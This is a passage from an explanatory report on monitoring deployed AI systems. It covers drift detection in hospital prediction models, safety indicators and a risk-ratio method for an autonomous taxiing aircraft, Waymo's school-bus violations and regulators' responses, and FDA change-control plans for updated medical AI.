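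Badea and colleagues also altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the contrast. The monitor of internal values raised the alarm in 97% of these tests and the monitor of scores in 52%. The team then tried to predict how much each alteration would worsen the models' probability estimates. The change in the average predicted probability was the best predictor, while signals from the internal values did no better than assuming the same average harm every time. However, an internal signal did best at predicting how much worse the models would become at ranking patients. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of harm it cares about before it chooses a monitor.

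Monitoring can catch real problems without true outcomes. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate deploying a model that predicts death within two weeks. Their detector compared the model's outputs on different groups of patients. It detected a change in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, and the model did become worse at ranking patients by risk in some groups, including those with respiratory disease. It detected no shift when two hospitals upgraded a third blood test.

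Subasri and colleagues detected no shift when they compared the whole COVID-19 pandemic period with earlier years, but they did detect one in April 2020, during the first wave, using a moving 14-day window. A long window can dilute the effect of a short crisis, but a shorter window contains fewer patients, so small changes are harder to detect.

### Two hospitals with identical scans

Without true outcomes, no detector can catch a change that leaves both the inputs and the program's outputs the same. For example, two hospitals could receive the same 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a faint pattern, and use identical programs that clear all 100. Two of those 100 patients have the disease at the first hospital, but 50 do at the second, where a new variant has arrived.

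A label-free monitor has the same information at both hospitals, including the images, the program's answers and its stated confidence. If it raises an alarm at the second hospital, it therefore also raises a false alarm at the first. If the monitor involves chance, its probability of raising an alarm is the same at both. Limiting the false-alarm rate at the first hospital to 5% therefore leaves only a 5% chance of detecting the disaster at the second.

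Label-free methods rule out one of the two hospitals in advance. Some assume that the relation between images and diseases never changes, so only the mix of images can change. Podkopaev and Ramdas doubt that this is realistic in medicine, where mutations and partly effective vaccines can change a disease's symptoms as well as how common it is. Others assume that the model's confidence remains a reliable guide to its errors. Zhang and colleagues point out that such assumptions are hard to validate, and checking them would require the true answers that the hospital lacks.

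A small number of true answers is enough to tell these two hospitals apart. A random sample of 200 scans would contain about 20 with the faint pattern. If experts diagnosed those 20 patients, they would find, on average, fewer than one with the disease at the first hospital and about ten at the second. An alarm set to go off at four or more cases would have less than a 0.1% chance of going off at the first hospital and more than a 99.8% chance at the second. So even a hospital with a sophisticated input monitor has good reason to pay for expert diagnoses of a random sample.

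### Four systems over two years

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) tracked four AI systems for 18 to 24 months each while staff at one large healthcare organisation used them in ordinary care. Nobody retrained the systems or changed their thresholds during that time. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions.

The study measured ranking and calibration separately. Ranking is the chance that a system gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the actual risks. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. With a slope of 0.71, if one patient's predicted odds are four times another's, the real odds are only about 2.7 times as high (4 to the power 0.71).

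| System | Time until the outcome is known | Ranking, before deployment → after six months | Calibration slope, before deployment → after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 1–3 days | 0.82 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.85 |
| Risk from CT and MR images | 7–30 days | 0.86 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.89 |

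The later figures cover the whole period from the seventh month onwards. During the first six months, the ward system's ranking score dropped only from 0.82 to 0.81, but its calibration slope had already fallen to 0.88. A hospital that tracked only ranking, as many do, would have noticed the problem late. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration should be a primary safety objective. But the imaging system had the largest fall in ranking and the smallest fall in calibration slope, so a hospital should watch both.

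Some warning signs could be detected without knowing outcomes. As calibration worsened, more of the systems' inputs, such as recent vital signs and laboratory results, were missing or still pending when the systems made their predictions. These problems were much more strongly associated with falling calibration than changes in patient demographics were. For the ward system, the standardised coefficients were −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.05 for demographics.

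A hospital can easily count missing inputs the same day, so the count is a useful signal. The study can't establish that missing inputs caused the decline, because any two things that change steadily over two years will be correlated, whatever their causes. It also covers only four systems in one organisation, so the rates of decline may not apply elsewhere.

### When a successful warning looks like a mistake

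Good care may also explain some of the decline. If a system warns that a patient will deteriorate and staff prevent it, the record shows a warning with no deterioration. Kopanitsa reports negative calibration intercepts for all four systems, which on the usual definition means that fewer patients had the outcome than the systems predicted. Either drift or good care could cause this. Kopanitsa discusses the problem but didn't measure it. The ward system's recorded outcome was transfer to intensive care, which staff decide on, so a warning might also cause the transfer that appears to confirm it.

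The effect can be large. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without help. The system warns about 160 patients, including 80 of the 100. Staff act on the warnings and prevent deterioration in 60 of those 80.

| | If nobody acted on the warnings | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorated after a warning | 80 | 20 |
| Patients who deteriorated without a warning | 20 | 20 |
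| Sensitivity (share of deteriorating patients with a warning) | 80% | 50% |
| Share of warnings that proved correct | 50% | 12.5% |

The system works just as well as before, but it looks much worse in the records, and increasingly so as staff save more patients. A manager might switch it off for that reason. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations of an unchanged model. Once the model had raised the proportion of patients treated by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was off by about 40%, and the measured share of its warnings that were correct was off by about 65%.

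A hospital could withhold the warnings from a random group of patients and measure the system's accuracy on them. This would give a clean answer, but it is hard to justify once the warnings have become part of normal care. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the warnings prevented, and add them back. In the example, the warnings prevented deterioration in 6% of all patients, and 16% of patients had a warning. The corrected share of correct warnings is

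12.5% + (6% ÷ 16%) = 12.5% + 37.5% = 50%

The method requires a good estimate of what the treatment achieves. If the hospital believed it had prevented 40 cases instead of 60, it would calculate 37.5% and might conclude that the system had drifted. To make the estimate, analysts must also assume that they have accounted for every important difference between treated and untreated patients, which no test can confirm. Ansari and colleagues have so far demonstrated the method only in simulations, for yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient.

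A simpler check is to track how often patients who received no warning deteriorate. In the example, 20 of these 840 patients did, or 2.4%, and that share is the same whether or not staff act on the warnings for other patients. Ansari and colleagues prove that this holds as long as the system affects care only through its warnings. If the share rises, successful treatment of other patients can't be the reason.

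### A duty to monitor without an agreed method

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), in which Rao, Keller and colleagues surveyed the state of monitoring. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They found no trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

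Participants also had trouble setting baselines, deciding how much deviation should trigger action, and obtaining reliable true answers. Some organisations had no plan for what to do after an alarm. The report focuses on generative AI, such as chatbots, and records what practitioners said without testing any methods. But the difficulties it lists closely match the hospital's, even though the hospital has a much narrower system and a clearer idea of what counts as an error.

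Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires monitoring even when true outcomes arrive late or never. The provider of a high-risk AI system must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. The provider must also write a monitoring plan. This duty will cover many diagnostic programs, because they are medical devices. It mostly won't cover cars, aircraft and ships' equipment, because the Act leaves them to their own sectors' rules.

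The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, respectively, so providers need to check which timetable is in force. The 2024 text also required the Commission to produce a template for the monitoring plan by February 2026, but the proposal would replace the template with guidance.

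Article 72 doesn't prescribe a statistical method, a threshold or a maximum delay. A provider might try to satisfy it by monitoring inputs alone, which would leave the second of the two hospitals unprotected. A regulator could more usefully ask how large a rise in errors the plan can detect and how long that will take, while leaving the choice of method to the provider. The department with 200 cases a month would answer that it needs about three months to detect a doubling, plus the time for the true answers to arrive.

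The provider will usually depend on its customers for those answers, because the hospital holds the patients' records. Article 72 lets the organisations that use the system supply data, but Rao and colleagues found that such sharing is still immature. Privacy rules may prevent a hospital from sharing what it knows, and a developer may not know how customers are using its model unless they report back.

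## How do monitoring results change the estimate of risk, and when should operation stop?

Suppose the alarm sounds in the small hospital department that handles 200 cases a month. The program's error rate has probably risen, but the staff still don't know how many more patients will be harmed, or whether to switch the program off while they investigate. To work that out, they need an account of how an error leads to an injury and what normally prevents it. A safety case should contain this account, so engineers have looked for ways to connect indicators to the safety case.

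### Indicators tied to claims and assumptions

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) to monitor whether the claims in a safety case are still true. Koopman, an engineer who helped write the standard, gives the example of a claim that a vehicle avoids pedestrians (2021). That claim depends on smaller claims that the vehicle detects pedestrians, steers around them, and stops if it can't steer around them. Each smaller claim can have its own SPI.

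Suppose a safety case claims that a car detects at least 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians before coming within 50 metres of them. The fleet meets 10,000 pedestrians a day, so the claim allows 10 late detections a day, but the logs for one day show 30. The company learns within a day that the claim is false, even though the cars braked in time and nobody was hurt. If it counted only collisions, it might not discover the problem for years.

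Leveson, in *Managing Operational Risk through an Assumption-Based Leading Safety Indicators Program*, proposes monitoring the assumptions behind a design, meaning the things its engineers took for granted. A presentation from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) applies her method to aviation. Accidents occur, on this view, when an assumption was wrong from the start or became wrong later, and the method has four steps. For the driverless shuttle they might look like this:

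1. Identify a vulnerability: dirt on the lenses can blind the cameras.
2. Identify the existing control and what it assumes: staff clean every lens every night.
3. Develop an indicator: the share of nights with a completed cleaning record.
4. Plan the action: a shuttle without a record stays in the depot.

If the share falls from 100% to 80%, the operator has a warning even though the cameras may still be detecting everyone. Leveson also recommends choosing which assumptions to monitor by whether they could plausibly fail, rather than by estimating how likely they are to fail. According to *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*, a journal version of her work, this helps control people's biases. For example, Uber's tests in Tempe relied on a human operator watching the road. Uber could see that the human operator might look away without estimating the probability,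 and it already had a camera it could use to check.

Both kinds of indicator can warn of harm before it occurs, because an accident usually requires several failures and the indicators count the earlier ones. They can't cover a claim or assumption that nobody wrote down. They also don't show how serious a failure is. A late detection at 50 metres could be trivial for a car at walking pace but very serious on a motorway.

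### The taxiing aircraft

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) proposes a way to calculate how much the risk has changed. Its example is an aircraft that taxis by itself along a wet runway at dusk, in poor visibility. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a conventional controller steers it along the centre line. The numbers in the example are illustrative.

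The accident to avoid is an overrun, in which the aircraft leaves the side of the runway. It can begin when something hides the centre-line markings. Several barriers can still prevent the overrun. One, perception failover, disengages the neural network when the aircraft deviates too far. The last is emergency braking.

Before the aircraft enters service, the developers test the failover 32 times. It works 24 times and fails 8. They represent these results as Beta(24, 8), a probability distribution that describes how plausible each possible success rate is. Its mean is 24/32, or 0.75. They also estimate that something hides the markings in 5% of taxi operations. With the other barriers included, the model gives a risk of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per operation, or about one overrun in 62,500 operations. Denney and Pai take this as the approved baseline.

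The operator then wants aircraft to clear the runway sooner, which is the kind of pressure that Rasmussen described. It lets the aircraft deviate further before the failover acts. Over the next ten operations in these conditions, the failover misses its original requirement four times. Updating the estimate only requires adding the new counts to the old ones:

Beta(24 + 6, 8 + 4) = Beta(30, 12)

The mean success rate falls to 30/42, or 0.714. Denney and Pai also count the four failures as four more cases of hidden markings, which raises that estimate from 5% to 6.7%. The model then gives an overrun risk of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. The *risk ratio* compares this with the baseline:

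2.386 / 1.5998 ≈ 1.49

Finally, the operator relaxes the emergency braking too, and its estimated success rate drops to 0.96. The other figures imply that the rate was about 0.996 before, so the brakes now fail about ten times as often.

| | Baseline | Failover relaxed | Braking relaxed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failover fails | 25% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Something hides the markings | 5% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
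| Emergency braking fails | About 0.4% | About 0.4% | 4% |
| Overruns per operation | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Risk ratio | 1 | 1.49 | 15 |

No aircraft has left the runway in this example. Even at the final level of risk, there would be a 79% chance of no overrun in 1,000 operations, so an operator who counted only overruns would probably see nothing wrong.

The method works only if the operator keeps counting failures against the original requirement. If it had redefined failure to match the relaxed setting, some or all of the four failures might not have been counted. Denney and Pai also suggest plotting the risk ratio over time, since a steady rise would be a sign of practical drift.

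### How much ten operations can show

In the example, the trigger for the failover is more than two failures in ten operations. Denney and Pai obtain it by adding one standard deviation, about 0.075, to the mean success rate of 0.75, which gives roughly 0.825, or about eight successes in ten. The failover therefore has to succeed more often than its baseline rate to avoid the trigger.

This causes many false alarms. If the failover still fails 25% of the time, as it did in the tests, more than two failures will occur in about 47% of batches of ten. Four or more will occur in about 22%, so the four failures that raised the risk ratio to 1.49 are weak evidence that relaxing the failover made it worse.

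The new distribution reflects some of this doubt. Its mean is only 0.036 lower than before, about half a standard deviation. But the risk ratio has no margin of error, because the prototype software propagates only the means through the model. Denney and Pai plan to propagate the uncertainty as well.

The update could also be too slow. The 32 tests used the original failover, but the ten operations used the relaxed one. Combining their results treats the two as the same barrier. On the ten operations alone, the failure rate is 40%, above the combined estimate of 28.6%.

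Longer exposure would help with both problems. Suppose the operator waits for 100 operations and sets the trigger at 34 failures:

| True failure rate | Alarm at 3 or more in 10 | Alarm at 34 or more in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (no change) | 47% | 3% |
| 40% | 83% | 91% |

With 40 failures in 100 operations, the combined estimate would rise to 36%, because the new evidence would outweigh the 32 tests. But if only one taxi operation in ten takes place on a wet runway at dusk, the operator must wait for 1,000 operations to observe 100 in those conditions, and the aircraft may be relying on a weakened barrier throughout.

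Conservative Bayesian inference, with its worst-case assumptions, would change the calculation in another way. Denney and Pai mention it but haven't explored it. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the failover fails between 15% and 25% of the time, and makes no statement about the other 10%. The worst case puts all of the 90% at a failure rate of 15%, where four failures in ten have a probability of only 0.040. It puts the other 10% at a failure rate of 40%, where their probability is 0.251. The assessor's remaining confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 25% is then

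(0.9 × 0.040) / (0.9 × 0.040 + 0.1 × 0.251) = 0.59

Confidence falls from 90% to 59%. This drop is a clearer signal than a small shift in the mean, and the assessor didn't have to claim to know a whole distribution. However, the method gives a bound on confidence rather than a single figure to use in the risk ratio.

### Checking the example's figures

Denney and Pai use an overall target of no more than one overrun in a million taxi operations. If a tenth of operations take place in the conditions of the example, a million operations include 100,000 of them, so they set a limit of one overrun in 100,000 for these conditions, or 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. With these illustrative figures, the approved baseline of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ is 60% above the limit, although the example assumes that the baseline meets the target.

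Even the limit is generous, because it lets this tenth of operations use the entire allowance of one overrun in a million, leaving none for the other nine tenths.

Denney and Pai first define the risk ratio as the current risk divided by the baseline, and then more generally as the risk divided by the target. For the three stages, dividing by the baseline gives 1, 1.49 and 15, and dividing by the target gives 1.6, 2.4 and 24. An operator needs both ratios, because a ratio of 1 against the baseline shows only that the risk has not changed since approval, not whether it meets the target.

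There is also an inconsistency in the counts. The update for the failover treats all ten operations as occasions when it had to act. The update for hidden markings assumes that they occurred in only four. If something hid the markings all ten times, the estimate for hidden markings should rise to 20/210, or 9.5%. If it happened only four times, the failover failed on every occasion, and its success rate should fall to 24/36, or 67%. Multiplying the chance of hidden markings by the chance that the failover fails shows the effect:

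| Counting | Hidden markings × failover fails | Increase over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5% × 25% = 1.25% | – |
| As published | 6.7% × 28.6% = 1.90% | 52% |
| Markings hidden 4 times | 6.7% × 33.3% = 2.22% | 78% |
| Markings hidden 10 times | 9.5% × 28.6% = 2.72% | 118% |

Either consistent version gives a larger increase than the published one. These errors are easy to correct and don't undermine the method, but they show that an operator must record how often each barrier had to act, as well as how often it failed.

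### Matching the response to the evidence

With a graded response, an operator can take minor, reversible actions on weak evidence and reserve more disruptive ones for strong evidence. Suspending the service after every alarm at three failures in ten would mean stopping unnecessarily about half the time, while waiting for near certainty would mean continuing to run with a broken barrier.

Suppose the operator sets three triggers for each batch of ten operations, and the failover's failure rate has doubled to 50% in one batch out of ten but is still 25% in the rest.

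| Failures in 10 | Response | Chance at 25% | Chance at 50% | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | Investigate: engineers review the recordings | 47% | 95% | 18% |
| 5 or more | Restrict: pilots steer on wet runways at dusk | 8% | 62% | 47% |
| 7 or more | Suspend: pilots steer everywhere | 0.4% | 17% | 85% |

More than four in five investigations would find nothing wrong, which is tolerable if each takes an afternoon. About half of the restrictions would be unnecessary, but they affect only a tenth of operations. Suspensions would nearly always be justified, but a doubled failure rate usually wouldn't trigger one, so restrictions have to provide most of the protection.

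Decisions should rest on more than event counts, because a single event can justify a restriction if it reveals that the system could kill someone in a way the safety case had ruled out. The operator should also decide beforehand what evidence would justify lifting a restriction, because the pressure to resume will start as soon as the service stops.

False alarms cost money, strand passengers and make staff more likely to ignore later alarms. Stopping a driverless taxi service could also cause injuries if its passengers switch to more dangerous cars, but a short pause would probably cause few. Even if the taxis never injured anyone, shifting a million miles of travel to human drivers would cause less than one additional injury at the American average of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The rate would be higher on city streets, but a pause of a few hours a day in one city would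 affect fewer than a million miles.

### Who can order a stop?

The operator can act fastest because it has the data and controls the vehicles. But it loses revenue when it stops operation, which is a good reason to name in advance the managers responsible for that decision and the conditions that trigger it. Outside bodies can act if the operator doesn't, but in the United States their powers vary considerably.

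The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, doesn't approve new vehicle systems in advance, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) explains. It investigates possible defects afterwards and can press for a recall. The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, can't enforce its recommendations, according to Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

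Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed an authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially in Texas. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* sets out how the state's motor vehicle department can restrict, suspend or revoke that authorisation. The department first notifies the company and gives it time to correct the problem. If the company doesn't certify that it has done so, the department issues a decision, which the company can challenge. If the case goes to a state hearing that isn't held within 60 days, the company gets its authorisation back immediately.

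Texas acts only if a vehicle is unsafe and its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. That is a high threshold for acting on an indicator designed to give early warning, because a vehicle might violate an important claim in its safety case many times before anyone could call serious injury likely.

California moved faster in November 2026. Three Waymo taxis had entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, and another reportedly failed to comply with a police vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone events caused no collisions or injuries. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). The cars may still use surface streets, so this graded response removed the dangerous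 situation without closing the whole service. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

### Who noticed the school-bus violations

Waymo's trouble with school buses began a year earlier, and nobody restricted the service. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on while children were still getting on or off.

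NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account. The software included a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released a version that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on to clear the road. The older feature had depended on the earlier predictions, and Leveson's method looks for this sort of broken assumption.

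On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded the first event that the company later linked to this behaviour. In October its engineers analysed a rise in the rate at which its cars were passing school buses, and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee ordered a fix outside the normal release schedule. The last car received it on 17 November, eight weeks after the first event.

The Austin school district found out separately that Waymo vehicles were passing its school buses. Its bus drivers had reported nothing. An incident in Georgia prompted the district to review recordings from its bus cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The Georgia incident also led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA (2025) reasoned that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely because the fleet was covering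 about two million miles a week.

### What they counted

Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin counted 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution lists six violations in Atlanta, starting in May.

These counts measure different things. The recalled software didn't exist in May, and most of the fleet didn't have it until mid-September. Some of the violations must therefore have had another cause, and fixing the August defect couldn't be expected to prevent those from happening again.

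None of the counts includes exposure. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says that its cars safely navigate thousands of school-bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers, who had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so that total can't be compared directly with Waymo's 19. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter for both, recorded by the same cameras.

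The law also doesn't set a permitted rate of violations. A car that passes stopped school buses half as often as people do still breaks the law, and every car with the same software may repeat the error. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning."

### Should Waymo have paused?

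The district asked Waymo to stop operating for four hours in the morning and four in the evening, when the district's buses are busiest. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined. On 24 November, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or planned to (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The following month, Waymo announced a recall but said it still wouldn't suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

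Waymo could argue that the risk was low, because no car had hit anyone in these events and, according to its recall report, the sensors for detecting people kept working while the cars passed the buses. By the end of January 2026, Austin and Atlanta had together recorded about 33 violations, none involving a collision. That record is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision risk as high as 9% per pass. The true risk is probably much lower, since the cars could still brake for a child, but the record can't establish that. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one case a student was crossing the street when the car moved off.

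A temporary restriction seems to have been the better choice, at least from 30 October, when Waymo knew the cause, until it had evidence that the fix worked. Its cars passed buses in both cities in the two weeks after that date. Waymo could have prevented this without closing the service, by keeping its cars away from bus routes at the busiest times or requiring them to stay stopped until the bus had gone.

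### What the fix achieved

Austin's count of violations had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Five of those came in the two months after 14 November, compared with 19 in the previous 12 weeks. The two months included school holidays, so part of the drop may reflect fewer days with buses running. If buses ran in only six of those weeks, the old rate would have produced about nine violations on average, and five or fewer about one time in ten by chance.

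One of the later violations had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

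The August defect doesn't explain this event, so repairing it correctly could have left the event's cause in place. A count of violations shows that the claim "the car stays stopped for school buses" is false. Finding out why requires separate indicators for the claims it depends on, such as whether the car recognises the signals, whether it waits long enough, and whether remote staff answer correctly.

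NHTSA says most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing its software fix. On 6 November 2026, the agency closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is withheld from the public filing.

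"Most" is hard to interpret without the total number of incidents and the exposure. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the three months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it. Then 60% came after the fix, even though the monthly rate fell from 6.7 to 3. If the fleet also grew, the rate per encounter fell further. The fix would have substantially reduced the behaviour without stopping it.

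*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that it has had no citations since March. If that is accurate and the buses' cameras kept recording, it is stronger evidence of improvement than anything from the first two months. Austin alone had been recording about three violations every two weeks, so several months of school without one would be very unlikely at the old rate. This would suggest that later changes stopped the violations, which the November fix had not done.

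The query, which was still open in late November, is not a finding that the fix failed. The NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026. Waymo has meanwhile recalled its software over closed freeway lanes, and this time it has stopped driving on freeways nationwide while it develops a fix. It was still working on that fix on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

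## How much may a learning system change before it must be accepted again?

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software update released in August 2025. Only some of the evidence from miles driven before that update applied to the new version.

Requiring a full new approval for every change delays useful corrections, but if no change requires one, the system in service can become very different from the one that was tested.

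### What carries over to a new version

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a car's software fails less than once in a million trips, and 90% confident that an update hasn't made it worse. The 5% and 10% doubts can add up, so confidence that the new version meets the same limit could be as low as 85%. After five such updates with no new evidence, confidence could be as low as 45%.

An easy way to strengthen the second belief is to run both versions on the same cases. Suppose the old version of the hospital's program has an error rate of 2%, and the two versions give different answers on 200 of 20,000 archived scans, or 1%. They are equally accurate where they agree, so the hospital knows without any new diagnoses that the new version's error rate on the archived scans can't exceed 3%. If experts then diagnose the 200 patients and find the new version right on 120 and the old one right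 on 80, the error rate has fallen by 40 in 20,000, to 1.8%.

The same argument is nearly useless for rare failures. If the old software fails once in a million trips and the two versions behave differently once in 10,000 trips, the new one could fail about 100 times as often. Recorded traffic also can't fully show what a new driving program would do, because other cars would have reacted differently if it had braked earlier than the old one did.

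Evidence about parts that an update doesn't change is the easiest to reuse. Brake tests remain valid, as does the proof of a runtime limit that doesn't depend on the learned software. Records of past hazards remain useful as test cases. Evidence about the model's own behaviour is the hardest to reuse, since retraining can change the model's answer to any input.

### Three ways to control change

| Regime | What the regulator accepts | When the system needs a new approval | Main weakness |
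|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | One version | At each significant change | Improvements wait, while the environment may drift |
| Changes approved in advance | One version and a plan for changing it | When a change falls outside the plan | Many small permitted losses can add up |
| Continual learning in service | A way of learning | Hard to say, since no version has a date | Every test result describes an earlier system |

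American regulation of medical devices developed around the first regime. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. If the maker wants to change it significantly, the FDA generally requires another submission.

### Changes approved in advance

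In December 2022 Congress created an exception. A maker can now submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its device, and if the FDA authorises both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without asking again. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. Like the edition of December 2024, it calls for three parts. For the hospital's program they might look like this:

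| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned, and the performance expected of them | Retrain the program on images from new scanners, for the same disease and the same patients |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand | Test on 4,000 unused scans from other hospitals, and reject any version whose sensitivity is more than one point below the original's |
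| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will reduce the risks | The program may get worse on old scanners, so report their results separately |

The plan covers changes that would otherwise need a new submission. For smaller changes, the manufacturer's ordinary quality records are enough. A change outside the plan, or one that fails the plan's criteria, still needs a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

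The guidance also covers software that changes itself. Healthcare Dive notes that makers should say whether changes will be automatic or manual, and whether all devices will get the same change or each site will get its own. But a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or for replacing the model at will, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out.

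Few makers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that they found plans for 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices (5.4%), but could not identify why more makers did not use them. One likely difficulty is that a maker must know what it will want to change, and how it will test the result, before the first version has been in service.

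The public records of these plans are also sometimes incomplete. Only 72% included all four elements the researchers looked for, and about a quarter included no plan for notifying users. A hospital may therefore be unable to find out how its program is allowed to change, or how the hospital would learn of a change.

Other regulators are adopting the idea. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) describes new guidance from an international forum of device regulators, intended to harmonise the rules for software. Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before sale and a new one after any "substantial modification". The Act exempts changes that the provider defined in the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* finds that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

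### One update under a plan

The program Fibresolve analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. Its maker has since built a second version, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the first version analyses the scan instead.

In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the system's maker, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Of the 83 patients who had the disease, the second version found 37 and the first found 34. Of the 217 without it, the second correctly identified 191 as disease-free and the first 188.

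The versions disagreed on ten patients, and those totals imply that the second was right about eight of them. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the update did no harm than that it helped, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues read it the same way.

The plan allowed the second version to be up to ten percentage points worse than the first on either measure. The maker had only 83 patients with the disease, which helps to explain this wide margin. Given how much the two versions disagreed, a one-point margin would have required about 3,700 such patients to give an equally good update an 80% chance of passing.

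If the new version had found four fewer patients than the first, instead of three more, it would probably still have met the ten-point margin. But the plan also required it to show a sensitivity above 30%, and finding 30 of 83 patients is not enough to show that. In this case, the fixed minimum gives more protection than the comparison with the first version.

Reusing the same patients for every update has two drawbacks. The scans date from 2005 to 2018, so they can't show how changes since then affect either version's performance. And a developer who tries many variants on one test set will eventually find one that does well by luck. If 20 variants were all exactly as sensitive as the first version, the best of them would appear about five points better on these 83 patients. Fibresolve's maker describes making a single planned change, so this risk is small for the second version but would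 be larger by the tenth.

### How ten small losses add up

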